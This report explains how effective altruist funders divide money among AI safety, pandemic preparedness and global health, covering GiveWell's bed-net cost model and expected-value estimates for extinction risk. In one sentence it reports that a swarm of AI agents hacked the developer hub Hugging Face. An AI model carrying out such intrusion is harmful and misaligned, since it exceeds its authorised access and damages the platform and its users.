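# How effective altruist donors divide money between AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global health

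## The causes, the funders and the terms of the choice

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then try to do it. It took shape in the late 2000s. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard, traces the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, because distance should not matter. Supporters also make an empirical claim, stated in *Effective altruism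 in depth*, that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

Donors in the movement usually choose a problem, or cause area, before they look at any charity. *Strategic Cause Selection*, an essay from Coefficient Giving, makes the case for that order. Coefficient Giving is the movement's largest grantmaker and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most philanthropists pick a cause because of a good teacher, a relative's illness or a story in the news, and only then put effort into choosing well within it. But some causes already attract far more money than others. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and receives about 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), which is some twelve times as much per death.

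A gap like this doesn't prove that tuberculosis research is a better use of money, since a field may lack funding because nobody knows how to use it. The case for funding work on lead poisoning is more complete because there are known ways to prevent it. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. Lead poisoning causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, but philanthropists gave only $10–15 million a year to address it before Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024. A donor who had already settled on cancer would not have compared it with lead poisoning.

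### Three causes

Global health here means cheap, well-studied help for people in poor countries, such as vaccines and malaria bed nets. It attracts donors because researchers can measure the results. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that such programmes can save a life for around $5,000. GiveWell specialises in producing estimates of this kind. The need grew in January 2025, when the US government froze much of its foreign aid, which included about $15 billion a year for global health. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) reports that GiveWell's researchers forecast a 35% fall in overall global health funding.

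Pandemic preparedness covers work to prevent, detect and contain outbreaks, including outbreaks of engineered pathogens. Donors pay to make a rare disaster less likely or less deadly, and they may never find out whether they succeeded. Open Philanthropy supported the field before COVID-19, but Berger concedes that the world's response was still "deeply suboptimal" and that governments have largely not made the necessary reforms since.

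AI safety covers research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, either because people lose control of a system or because someone uses one to do harm, such as designing a deadly pathogen. Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, when very few people thought about the subject at length. Its grants have visibly added people and institutions to the field. Over 80% of the researchers who trained at MATS, a fellowship it has supported since 2019, went on to work in AI safety. In 2026 OpenAI called in Redwood Research, another grantee, to analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked the developer hub Hugging Face, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Nobody can measure how much risk all this has removed.

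Farm animal welfare, another large cause in the movement, receives about a tenth of the money. This report discusses it only where it affects how donors divide money among the other three causes.

### Who pays and who chooses

Donors often do not pick the grants their money funds. The 2025 sums below come from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo from Giving What We Can.

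| Organisation | Who supplies the money | Who selects the grants | Moved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz | Its own programme staff | about $1 billion |
| GiveWell | Donors other than Coefficient Giving, whose grants fall in the row above | Its research staff | about $490 million |
| Founders Pledge | Wealthy people who have pledged to give | Its researchers recommend; members also give elsewhere | about $180 million |
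| Longview Philanthropy | Very wealthy donors | Its grantmaking staff | about $30 million |
| Giving What We Can | Mostly people who pledge a share of income | Donors, guided by outside evaluators | about $30 million |

Coefficient Giving began in 2011 as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. It still depends heavily on one couple, though that is slowly changing. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than double the year before (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

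### The terms

Comparisons between the causes rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this rule and calls it a good approximation, though a risk-averse person may not value the two equally.

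A donor needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness of a cause, which is the good that the next dollar would do. This can be far below the average. For example, mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may find little left to pay for.

A funding bar is the minimum expected benefit per dollar that a funder requires of a grant. A grant that is unlikely to succeed can still meet the bar if success would do enough good. Coefficient Giving's Global Health and Wellbeing teams use a bar of 1,000 units of benefit per dollar, in an in-house unit written CG$. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a post in which Dylan Matthews, who writes for the organisation, applies this bar to the Jones Act, a century-old US shipping law. At that bar, the teams would spend $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing the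 law's repeal forward by ten years. This implies that ten years without the law is worth about CG$170 billion, because 1% of that is CG$1.7 billion, or 1,000 units for each dollar spent.

The usual unit for health is the healthy life-year, one year of life in full health. Health economists count gains in QALYs (quality-adjusted life-years) and losses in DALYs (disability-adjusted life-years). Conversions between QALYs and lives saved are approximate: 80,000 Hours equates 100 QALYs with two lives saved in one of its tables and with three in another.

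AI safety and pandemic preparedness both address global catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a worldwide scale, for instance from a severe engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI. Existential risks are narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover. The distinction matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. A donor who rejects longtermism may still fund pandemic defences to protect people alive today.

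80,000 Hours, which takes the longtermist view, has published a table of exchange rates, one of which equates a 0.01% reduction in the risk of extinction with saving 10 million healthy life-years every year. It describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors often have to compare whole problems before anyone has costed a single project. For this they use a framework that Coefficient Giving created and that 80,000 Hours, with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later put into numbers. It consists of three ratios:

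- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is marginal cost-effectiveness.

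In a hypothetical example, a disease causes the loss of 1 million healthy life-years, and funders spend $10 million a year on it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 healthy life-years. Assume that 1% more money, or $100,000, would solve 0.1% of the problem. One extra dollar increases spending by 0.00001%, so it would save 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 healthy life-years, which works out to $100 per healthy life-year.

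If spending on the same disease rises to $50 million, each extra dollar is a smaller percentage increase, so neglectedness falls by a factor of five. Whether the next dollar does less good depends on returns. If they are constant, every $100,000 still solves 0.1% of the problem. A 1% increase is now $500,000 and solves 0.5%, so tractability rises fivefold and exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. If returns diminish logarithmically, a 1% increase solves 0.1% at any level of spending, and the price of a healthy life-year rises to $500.

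| Spending and returns | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Healthy life-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| $50 million, constant returns | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |
| $50 million, logarithmic returns | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

The amount that others already spend on a cause is a reason to look elsewhere only if returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they normally do, probably logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. It allows that returns may increase at very small scales, and more often inside a single organisation than across a field. Neglect is not always a good sign, since other funders may have stayed away for sound reasons. If nobody yet spends anything on a cause, any new money is an infinite percentage increase, and the formula breaks down.

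The inputs are also rough. Under 80,000 Hours' scoring, some problems are 10,000 times more pressing than others, but its staff don't believe the real differences are that large. Scores also depend on how broadly a donor defines a problem. "Combating malaria" will score better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it. Coefficient Giving now puts more weight on importance than it once did and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to predict. For example, it made early grants to campaigners for more housing in American cities when the cause looked close to hopeless, and the movement has since won major laws in New York and California.

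A more basic problem is that the ratios don't define "good done." Two donors can agree on every percentage and still disagree about whether a healthy life-year today outweighs a small reduction in extinction risk. Berger argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that most answers to such questions lead to giving one cause the entire budget. Coefficient Giving therefore uses shared units within its portfolio areas, but divides the budget between very different kinds of good according to how much weight it puts on the worldview behind each.

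### Where the money goes

Moore estimates that the movement's organisations moved a total of about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. About 50% of the 2025 total went to global health, about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, about 10% to animal welfare and about 5% to climate change. The catastrophic-risk share, which combines AI with pandemics, rose from about 20% in 2024. The Open Philanthropy website, which carried Basnak and Snowden's *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers program* (2025), listed biosecurity, AI, forecasting and "capacity building" under global catastrophic risks.

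These shares are approximate. Moore made the breakdown with help from the AI model Claude and calls it "a rough look". The spreadsheet behind it is not public, and several funders did not report. He counts only money that reached charities recommended or funded by an impact-focused evaluator, which excludes roughly $120 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell also dominate the result, together accounting for about three-quarters of the money on the rounded sums above (Moore puts it at about 80%). All of GiveWell's money went to global health, while Coefficient Giving put about 50% of its money into catastrophic risks and about 35% into global health. Coefficient Giving's choices produced the whole of the reported rise in the catastrophic-risk share, which without it fell from about 20% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025.

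Even that rise may be partly due to a change in categories. Moore and Hoeijmakers put about 10% of the 2024 total under "meta charities", which do good indirectly, for instance by raising money for other charities. The 2025 breakdown has no such category. If most of that money has moved under the catastrophic-risk heading, the comparable share for 2024 was nearer 30%, and most of the increase in share disappears. The dollar amount still rose, from $360 million (30% of $1.2 billion) to $600 million (30% of $2 billion).

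Longer trends are harder to establish. Maule (2022), in *Historical EA funding data*, collected public grant records and found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. He left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, which had gone to areas such as criminal justice reform. Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update*, rebuilt the series from the grant databases of four large funders and summary figures from a fifth, removed double counting, and converted everything to 2025 dollars. At first he saw a steady decline in funding since 2022, the year of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had briefly been a major source of money for the movement. He also thought that AI and other longtermist work was displacing global health.

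Readers soon found gaps in the data. Open Philanthropy's public database was missing perhaps half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025, GiveWell expected to grant far more than the records implied, and Founders Pledge and Longview were not included. One reader also noted that longtermist funding had fallen by 13% between 2022 and 2024 and global health funding by only 9%, which does not suggest that health was being squeezed. Rubens added the missing sources and withdrew the claim of overall decline. But his fuller figures for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable with those for earlier years, so the series does not show how the shares have changed over a decade. He now refers readers to a grants database, introduced in *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), that covers only funders that publish their figures.

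The 2025 split is already out of date. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving was on track in September 2026 to give away $2 billion within the year. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that by the end of November Coefficient Giving had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028.

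## GiveWell: what a dollar buys in global health

Before it recommends a grant, GiveWell estimates how much good the money will do and compares that estimate with its funding bar. Its grants for insecticide-treated bed nets illustrate this well, because the model is fairly short and the evidence is better than for most programmes. In August 2025 it recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys nets and monitors their use, to run a campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell (2026) estimates that the grant will save a life for every $3,700 and do 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark.

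### From a net to a death averted

The model starts with the cost of getting one young child to sleep under a net. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) calculates this for Uganda, where a net cost $4.25 to buy and deliver, households used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each used net, and 17% of the population was under five. The cost per child was therefore $4.25 ÷ (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), or about $22.

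For Ituri the figure is $24, and the rest of the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five reached | $9.6 million ÷ $24 | 400,000 |
| Those who would otherwise have slept without a net | 400,000 × 76% | 304,000 |
| Child-years of protection | 304,000 × 1.5 years | 456,000 |
| Malaria deaths expected without nets | 456,000 × 1.1% a year | about 5,000 |
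| Deaths averted | 5,000 × 50% | about 2,500 |
| Cost per under-five death averted | $9.6 million ÷ 2,500 | about $3,800 |

The campaign will hand out 4.4 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 400,000 children toward this grant because the grant pays only for delivery. GiveWell had already bought the nets with an earlier grant. It bases the count on the full cost per child of buying and delivering nets, so the count covers only the delivery money's share of the campaign.

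The 1.1% is the least certain input. Records of what children die from are unreliable in countries with a lot of malaria, so GiveWell starts from the modelled estimates of the Global Burden of Disease project and adds deaths to which malaria contributed indirectly. For the DRC as a whole, it attributes 35.5% of under-five deaths directly to malaria and adds 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, which brings the share to 56%. A study of tissue samples from dead children in Sierra Leone, where transmission is similarly high, found that malaria had contributed to 43% of deaths. GiveWell's staff put the 25th to 75th percentile range for the Ituri rate at 0.44% to 1.8%. Varying only this rate across that range gives a final result between 6x and 25x.

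GiveWell bases the 50% mainly on a Cochrane review of 23 randomised trials, which found that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. It then adjusts that result for each location, partly because mosquitoes have become more resistant to the insecticide since the trials.

GiveWell also changed some inputs to fit Ituri. Surveys suggested that people there use nets less than other Congolese do, so for Ituri it reduced its national estimate of net use by 15%, to 62%. It would have reduced the estimate further, but the surveyors had probably visited just before or during a net campaign, when the old nets had worn out. It also made a bigger deduction for nets that go missing, since few monitors can work in person amid armed insecurity.

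### Lives and income on one scale

Nets also raise incomes, because children who avoid malaria seem to earn more as adults. To add this benefit to the deaths averted, GiveWell gives each outcome a moral weight, which is its value in common units. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. Under the current weights (GiveWell, 2025), preventing a newborn's death counts as 84 units, a five-year-old's as 134 and a forty-year-old's as 86. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3.

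GiveWell's staff used to supply these weights themselves, and in early 2019 their combined result was 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey poor people in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Measuring peoples preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that the 1,820 respondents put a higher value on averting death than earlier extrapolations had, and consistently preferred to save children under five. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and used the answers to vary the weights by age.

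GiveWell (2026) also uses the unit to define its benchmark. It estimates the cost of doubling consumption for a year for a person who lives on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. The resulting benchmark is about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or roughly $330 per unit. A "6x" programme produces a unit for about $55 and an "8x" programme for about $42.

GiveWell's 2023 report on mosquito nets assigned a weight of 116 to averting the average under-five malaria death. At that weight, averting 2,500 deaths in Ituri is worth 290,000 units of value, or 0.03 per dollar, which is about ten times the benchmark. GiveWell's own figure is 9x, and rounding probably explains the difference. Several adjustments then raise GiveWell's figure to 16x.

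| Adjustment | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under-five deaths averted | | 9x |
| Add deaths averted at older ages and higher later income (under-five deaths are 63% of the benefit) | ÷ 0.63 | 14.3x |
| Further benefits and drawbacks of the programme | × 1.53 | 21.9x |
| Factors specific to the charity | × 0.75 | 16.4x |
| Other funders' money that the grant draws in | × 0.99 | 16.2x |
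| Other funders' money that the grant displaces | × 0.96 | 15.6x, rounded to 16x |

The final cost per life saved, $3,700, is almost the same as the $3,800 in the first table because two corrections roughly cancel out. Including deaths prevented over the age of five, with a weight of 73 that also comes from the 2023 report, adds about 40% to the number of lives saved. The last three adjustments in the table reduce it by nearly 30%.

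GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. It uses them mainly to judge whether a programme meets its bar for funding, and is much less confident when comparing programmes that meet it.

### Why the bar fell

GiveWell tries to set its bar so that it can fund everything it finds above it. If it expects more money, it can lower the bar, and if it expects less, it may have to raise it. The bar was 10x in June 2023 and 8x in a November 2025 update (GiveWell, 2025). By May 2026 it was 6x.

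GiveWell most recently lowered its bar because its expected funding had grown. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) estimates that the lower bar may allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that GiveWell might not otherwise have made. The $1 billion commitment is from Coefficient Giving, which equates its own bar of 1,000 units per dollar to roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's scale.

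A lower bar means GiveWell will pay more for the same result. If a programme's only benefit were preventing malaria deaths among children under five, GiveWell could pay up to about $4,800 per death prevented with a bar of 8x, and up to about $6,400 with a bar of 6x. Most of the programmes it funds are still well above the bar, so the average dollar it grants does more good than the last dollar.

Cash transfers remain below GiveWell's funding threshold. Until November 2025, GiveWell based its benchmark on the flagship programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households. New research then led GiveWell to conclude that this programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. GiveWell now calculates the benchmark separately, but the value hardly changed, so older estimates expressed as multiples of the benchmark are still comparable with new ones.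 GiveDirectly notes that GiveWell has not directed funds to it since 2015.

GiveWell approved 131 grants worth $418 million in 2025. Moore's figure of about $490 million for that year is closer to the amount raised, which GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) puts at $516 million from donors other than Coefficient Giving. GiveWell tries to begin each year with enough money for that year's grants, so most of what it raised in 2025 was for later use. By July 2026 it had committed over $400 million more, and in the autumn its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) put the expected total for the year at over $1 billion.

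### The aid cuts and the largest grant

The Ituri grant was partly a response to the American aid cuts. The US government is the largest donor to the Global Fund, which is one of the largest funders of malaria programmes. After the cuts, the Global Fund reduced the DRC's malaria budget by 12% ($35 million) and expected to drop planned campaigns in two provinces. It had never committed to Ituri, and GiveWell now saw only a 5% chance that anyone else would pay.

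GiveWell's model depends heavily on whether other funders would replace its money. In 2023 GiveWell thought there was a 20% to 60% chance that they would do so for nets if it withdrew. It deducted 32% of the benefit in Uganda for this reason, and 4% in Ituri. When other funders cut back, more of what GiveWell pays for would not have happened without it.

Such judgements can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the Global Fund's DRC team told GiveWell that it might be able to keep its original commitments for the year after all. The Ituri campaign may be late. GiveWell had put an 80% chance on it starting by December 2026, but the Against Malaria Foundation's *Ituri Province (Phase 2/2) 2027, Congo (Dem. Rep.)* gives a date of July 2027 for what appears to be the same nets.

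GiveWell's *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts* forecast that US spending on global health could fall by half. In 2025, GiveWell made 25 grants, worth $53 million, that directly addressed gaps left by the cuts. About two-thirds of that money went to malaria, and much of the rest to treating malnutrition and syphilis. GiveWell granted about $50 million more in the first half of 2026, including for HIV treatment and family planning. It looked for the most cost-effective gaps rather than trying to replace the lost money in general. In some cases, it guaranteed a programme's funding so that the programme could keep going while its usual funders decided what to do.

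Its largest grant followed in May 2026. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) sets out the case for giving AMF $276 million to buy 92 million nets and pay for part of their distribution. Coefficient Giving is providing $212 million and GiveWell $64 million. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. It again estimates 16x, with a middle range of 5.4x to 20.8x, so the lower end is just under the bar.

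Only 46 million of the nets count as additional, because without the grant the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. With the grant, GiveWell expects it to spend the same sum on delivery alone. Dividing $276 million by 46 million gives the $6 that GiveWell quotes for each extra net. The aid cuts only partly explain the gap, because the Global Fund also limits any one country to 10% of its malaria money. AMF estimated that 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces, with 74 million people, would have no campaign without the grant.

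About $54 million of the grant is for second campaigns in up to five provinces where malaria is worst. The reason, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, is that the share of children under one who sleep under a net falls from more than 80% just after a campaign to about half after two years and about 20% after three.

### Objections

The moral weights are the easiest part of the model to criticize. GiveWell itself describes them as the product of "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments" and says that it remains unsatisfied with them. The survey in Ghana and Kenya had problems too. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, a substantial share of respondents chose to save a life no matter how many cash transfers the interviewer offered instead. This may be their sincere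 moral view, or they may have answered this way because the choice was hypothetical.

The Happier Lives Institute compares charities by their effect on people's own ratings of their lives. Its unit is the WELLBY, a one-point rise in life satisfaction (on a scale of 0 to 10) for one person for one year. The institute's *Against Malaria Foundation comprehensive summary* values each life that AMF saves at between 20 and 267 WELLBYs, depending on the philosophical view of death. The top figure assumes that death is bad because it deprives the child of all the good years to come. The bottom figure is almost exactly the sum of the benefits from higher income (12.51) and from sparing the family grief (7.26), so it puts no value on the child's own survival.

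The Ituri shares allow a rough estimate of the effect on GiveWell's results. If GiveWell doubled the value of income relative to life, the grant would fall from 16x to about 10x and still pass easily. If survival had no value, the grant would score a little over 3x from its income benefit alone. Moderate disagreement about the weights therefore wouldn't rule out bed nets, but it could change whether programmes near the bar qualify.

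GiveWell (2025) replies that its moral weights are "a necessary tool, not an absolute truth." It expanded its research into programmes that raise incomes partly because some of its donors, its staff and the people its grants are meant to help care more about income than the weights imply. It has also commissioned new work on the weights. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a grant of about $300,000 for a literature review and pilot surveys.

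A different worry is that a trial in one place may be a poor guide to a campaign somewhere else many years later. The income effects are the weakest link. They rest on two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns, and although GiveWell discounts the estimate by 70%, in 2023 they still made up 25% to 40% of the modelled benefits of nets. GiveWell said that it was "nervous" about this. (In Ituri the share is 21%.)

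GiveWell now has a more direct check on deaths. Before making the $276 million grant, its researchers used a national survey to compare children born just before and just after past net campaigns in rural, high-malaria parts of the DRC. *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality. GiveWell's model had predicted 28% fewer malaria deaths, which implies a fall of at most 14% in all deaths, since malaria may cause up to half of deaths in these areas.

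The match is encouraging, but the survey's estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.8 percentage point drop in mortality to a 0.3 point rise, so the first-year result alone is compatible with no effect. The evidence is stronger when the researchers test all the groups born after a campaign together (p = 0.021). GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and plans to submit it for peer review.

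Other critics think the approach is too narrow. Children in the DRC die of malaria partly because the country is poor and its government can't provide basic health care. On this view, buying nets leaves these causes in place, and even a small chance of faster economic growth or better government might be worth more. Nobody can run a randomised trial on a country's growth rate, so a funder that relies on trials will tend to overlook such chances.

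GiveWell has partly addressed this criticism. Its All Grants Fund can pay for policy change and riskier projects, and in 2025, for the first time, most of its money (71%) went to programmes outside its four top charities. But only 3% went to livelihoods programmes, which aim to raise the incomes of particular households rather than change national policy. Coefficient Giving lends the critics some indirect support by naming its growth funds and aid policy work among the more cost-effective opportunities it has found since 2019.

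Large grants can also change how much other funders spend. GiveWell will supply roughly two-thirds of the money for the DRC's mosquito-net campaigns in 2027–2029, and it lists other funders' reactions among its main uncertainties. If those funders spend less on malaria in response, now or in later years, some of the benefit will be lost.

### Outcomes that can be counted

GiveWell can test most of its model by observation, though not its moral weights. Malaria kills so many children in the DRC that a household survey can detect a change in deaths. Net campaigns happen every few years, and AMF typically sends surveyors to homes 9, 18 and 27 months after each one to see whether people still use their nets. *Podcast Episode 29* discusses GiveWell's "lookbacks", which compare a past grant's expected and actual results. GiveWell is also setting aside a further $6–20 million over three years for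 independent field surveys (*Survey Delivery Units*).

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so donors to AI safety have no observed rate to use in place of Ituri's 1.1% a year. They also have no equivalent of the 23 net trials to show how much a grant would lower the risk of a catastrophe.

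## Estimating what a dollar buys against extinction risk

Donors who fund AI safety assume that a given sum lowers the probability of extinction by some small amount, and multiply that amount by the number of people who would otherwise die. They then compare the result with the number of lives the same sum would save if spent on bed nets. Most of the disagreement is about how large the reduction is and which people to count.

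### Counting only people alive today

Suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.99%. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × 0.0001, or 800,000, which comes to $1,250 per life. If the reduction is only a tenth as large, each life costs ten times as much.

| Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
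|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |

Good global health programmes save a life for around $5,000, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 lives, or one in 40,000 people alive today. Spending the $1 billion on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points. A donor who thinks it would lower the risk by more than that has a reason to fund AI safety, even if they give no weight to future generations.

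The break-even point changes slightly if deaths are weighted by age. Nets mostly save small children, and under GiveWell's moral weights a death at forty counts for about a quarter less than a small child's death from malaria. If everyone who died in the catastrophe were forty, the money would have to reduce the risk by about 0.0034 percentage points. The date of the catastrophe matters more. If it came in 2090, most of today's 8 billion people would already have died of other causes, and many of those the grant protected would be people not yet born today.

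### Where the risk figures come from

Nobody has measured any of the reductions in that table. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points out that a proper trial would need many copies of the world, some with the grant and some without. At best, researchers could test intermediate results, for example by comparing applicants a fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. That might show that the fellowship produces AI safety researchers, but not how much safer each researcher makes the world.

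Published estimates therefore start from judgement. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points. They deliberately chose low figures, since experts tend to put the risk at 1–10%, and they admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for their estimate. With a 5% risk, the median answer in one survey of AI researchers, the same method gives a reduction of 0.05 points and a cost of $250 per life instead of $12,500.

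NunoSempere's estimate covers the whole AI safety community. He guesses that it has so far reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that it consists of 300 to 10,000 people who have each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points. He made the estimate for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it. He also collected other people's figures, which the table below converts into a cost per life, assuming a population of 8 billion.

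| Estimate | Cost of 0.01 points | Cost per life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | up to $10 billion | up to $12,500 | Deliberately low assumptions |
| Linch, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum | $100 million–$1 billion | $125–$1,250 | "Gut feeling" about the available grants |
| Default settings in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation | $133–333 million | $170–$420 | Illustration only |
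| NunoSempere | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion | $2–$1,600 | A guess at what the field has achieved |

(NunoSempere converts the Rethink Priorities settings to $1.6–4 million, but $8–20 billion for a 0.6-point reduction comes to the figures shown here.)

The estimates in three of the four rows beat bed nets across their whole range, but this is less persuasive than it looks. The result in the last row depends almost entirely on how much risk the field has removed, and NunoSempere chose his upper limit of 2 points mainly because 5 seemed clearly too high. SoGive noted that it suspected the true figure could be higher. NunoSempere's method also gives an average for all past work, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would do. His simulated costs have a median of about $27 million per 0.01 points but a mean of about $94 billion, presumably because the field has achieved almost nothing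 in some simulations.

NunoSempere also warns against confusing what a reduction in extinction risk is worth with what it costs. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy once mentioned an internal estimate that valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. Spending less than that would beat more conventional philanthropy, but a donor willing to pay $20 billion should still look for someone who can achieve the same reduction for $1 billion.

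### Adding future generations

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that AI safety spending would reduce extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, bed nets save more than twice as many expected lives per dollar as AI safety if only present people count. AI safety does better if future people count as well, because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument, which he called "astronomical waste." If humanity one day settles other star systems, its population could become so large that each year of delay forgoes an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. If a settled future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction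 risk. Greaves and MacAskill summarise his conclusion as being that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, should try to maximise the chance that humanity settles space at all.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, meaning everything after roughly the next hundred years. The paper takes bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000 (0.025 lives per $100), as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term. It then looks for at least one option whose expected benefit to the far future is many times larger.

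Estimating what a dollar buys against extinction risk requires an expected number of future lives. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, it has about 10,000 centuries left. At 10 billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁴ lives. If it fills the Milky Way, the figure is 10³⁶, and with conscious digital minds it is 10⁴⁵. An average over such scenarios depends almost entirely on the largest one with a non-negligible probability. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, 10¹⁸ as a low one, and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" estimate for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper also reaches 10¹⁴, but by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years with 10 billion lives per century.

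If $1 billion reduces the risk of the catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting it. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that saves 100 lives in expectation. The table shows the results for each population estimate.

| Expected lives per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
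| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI safety beats bed nets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth, whereas both inputs to the AI estimate are assumptions.

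Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of sceptical assumptions that would reverse the result. In their example, there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that chance. AI safety then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. Greaves and MacAskill consider these assumptions unreasonable, though they grant that the issue is contentious.

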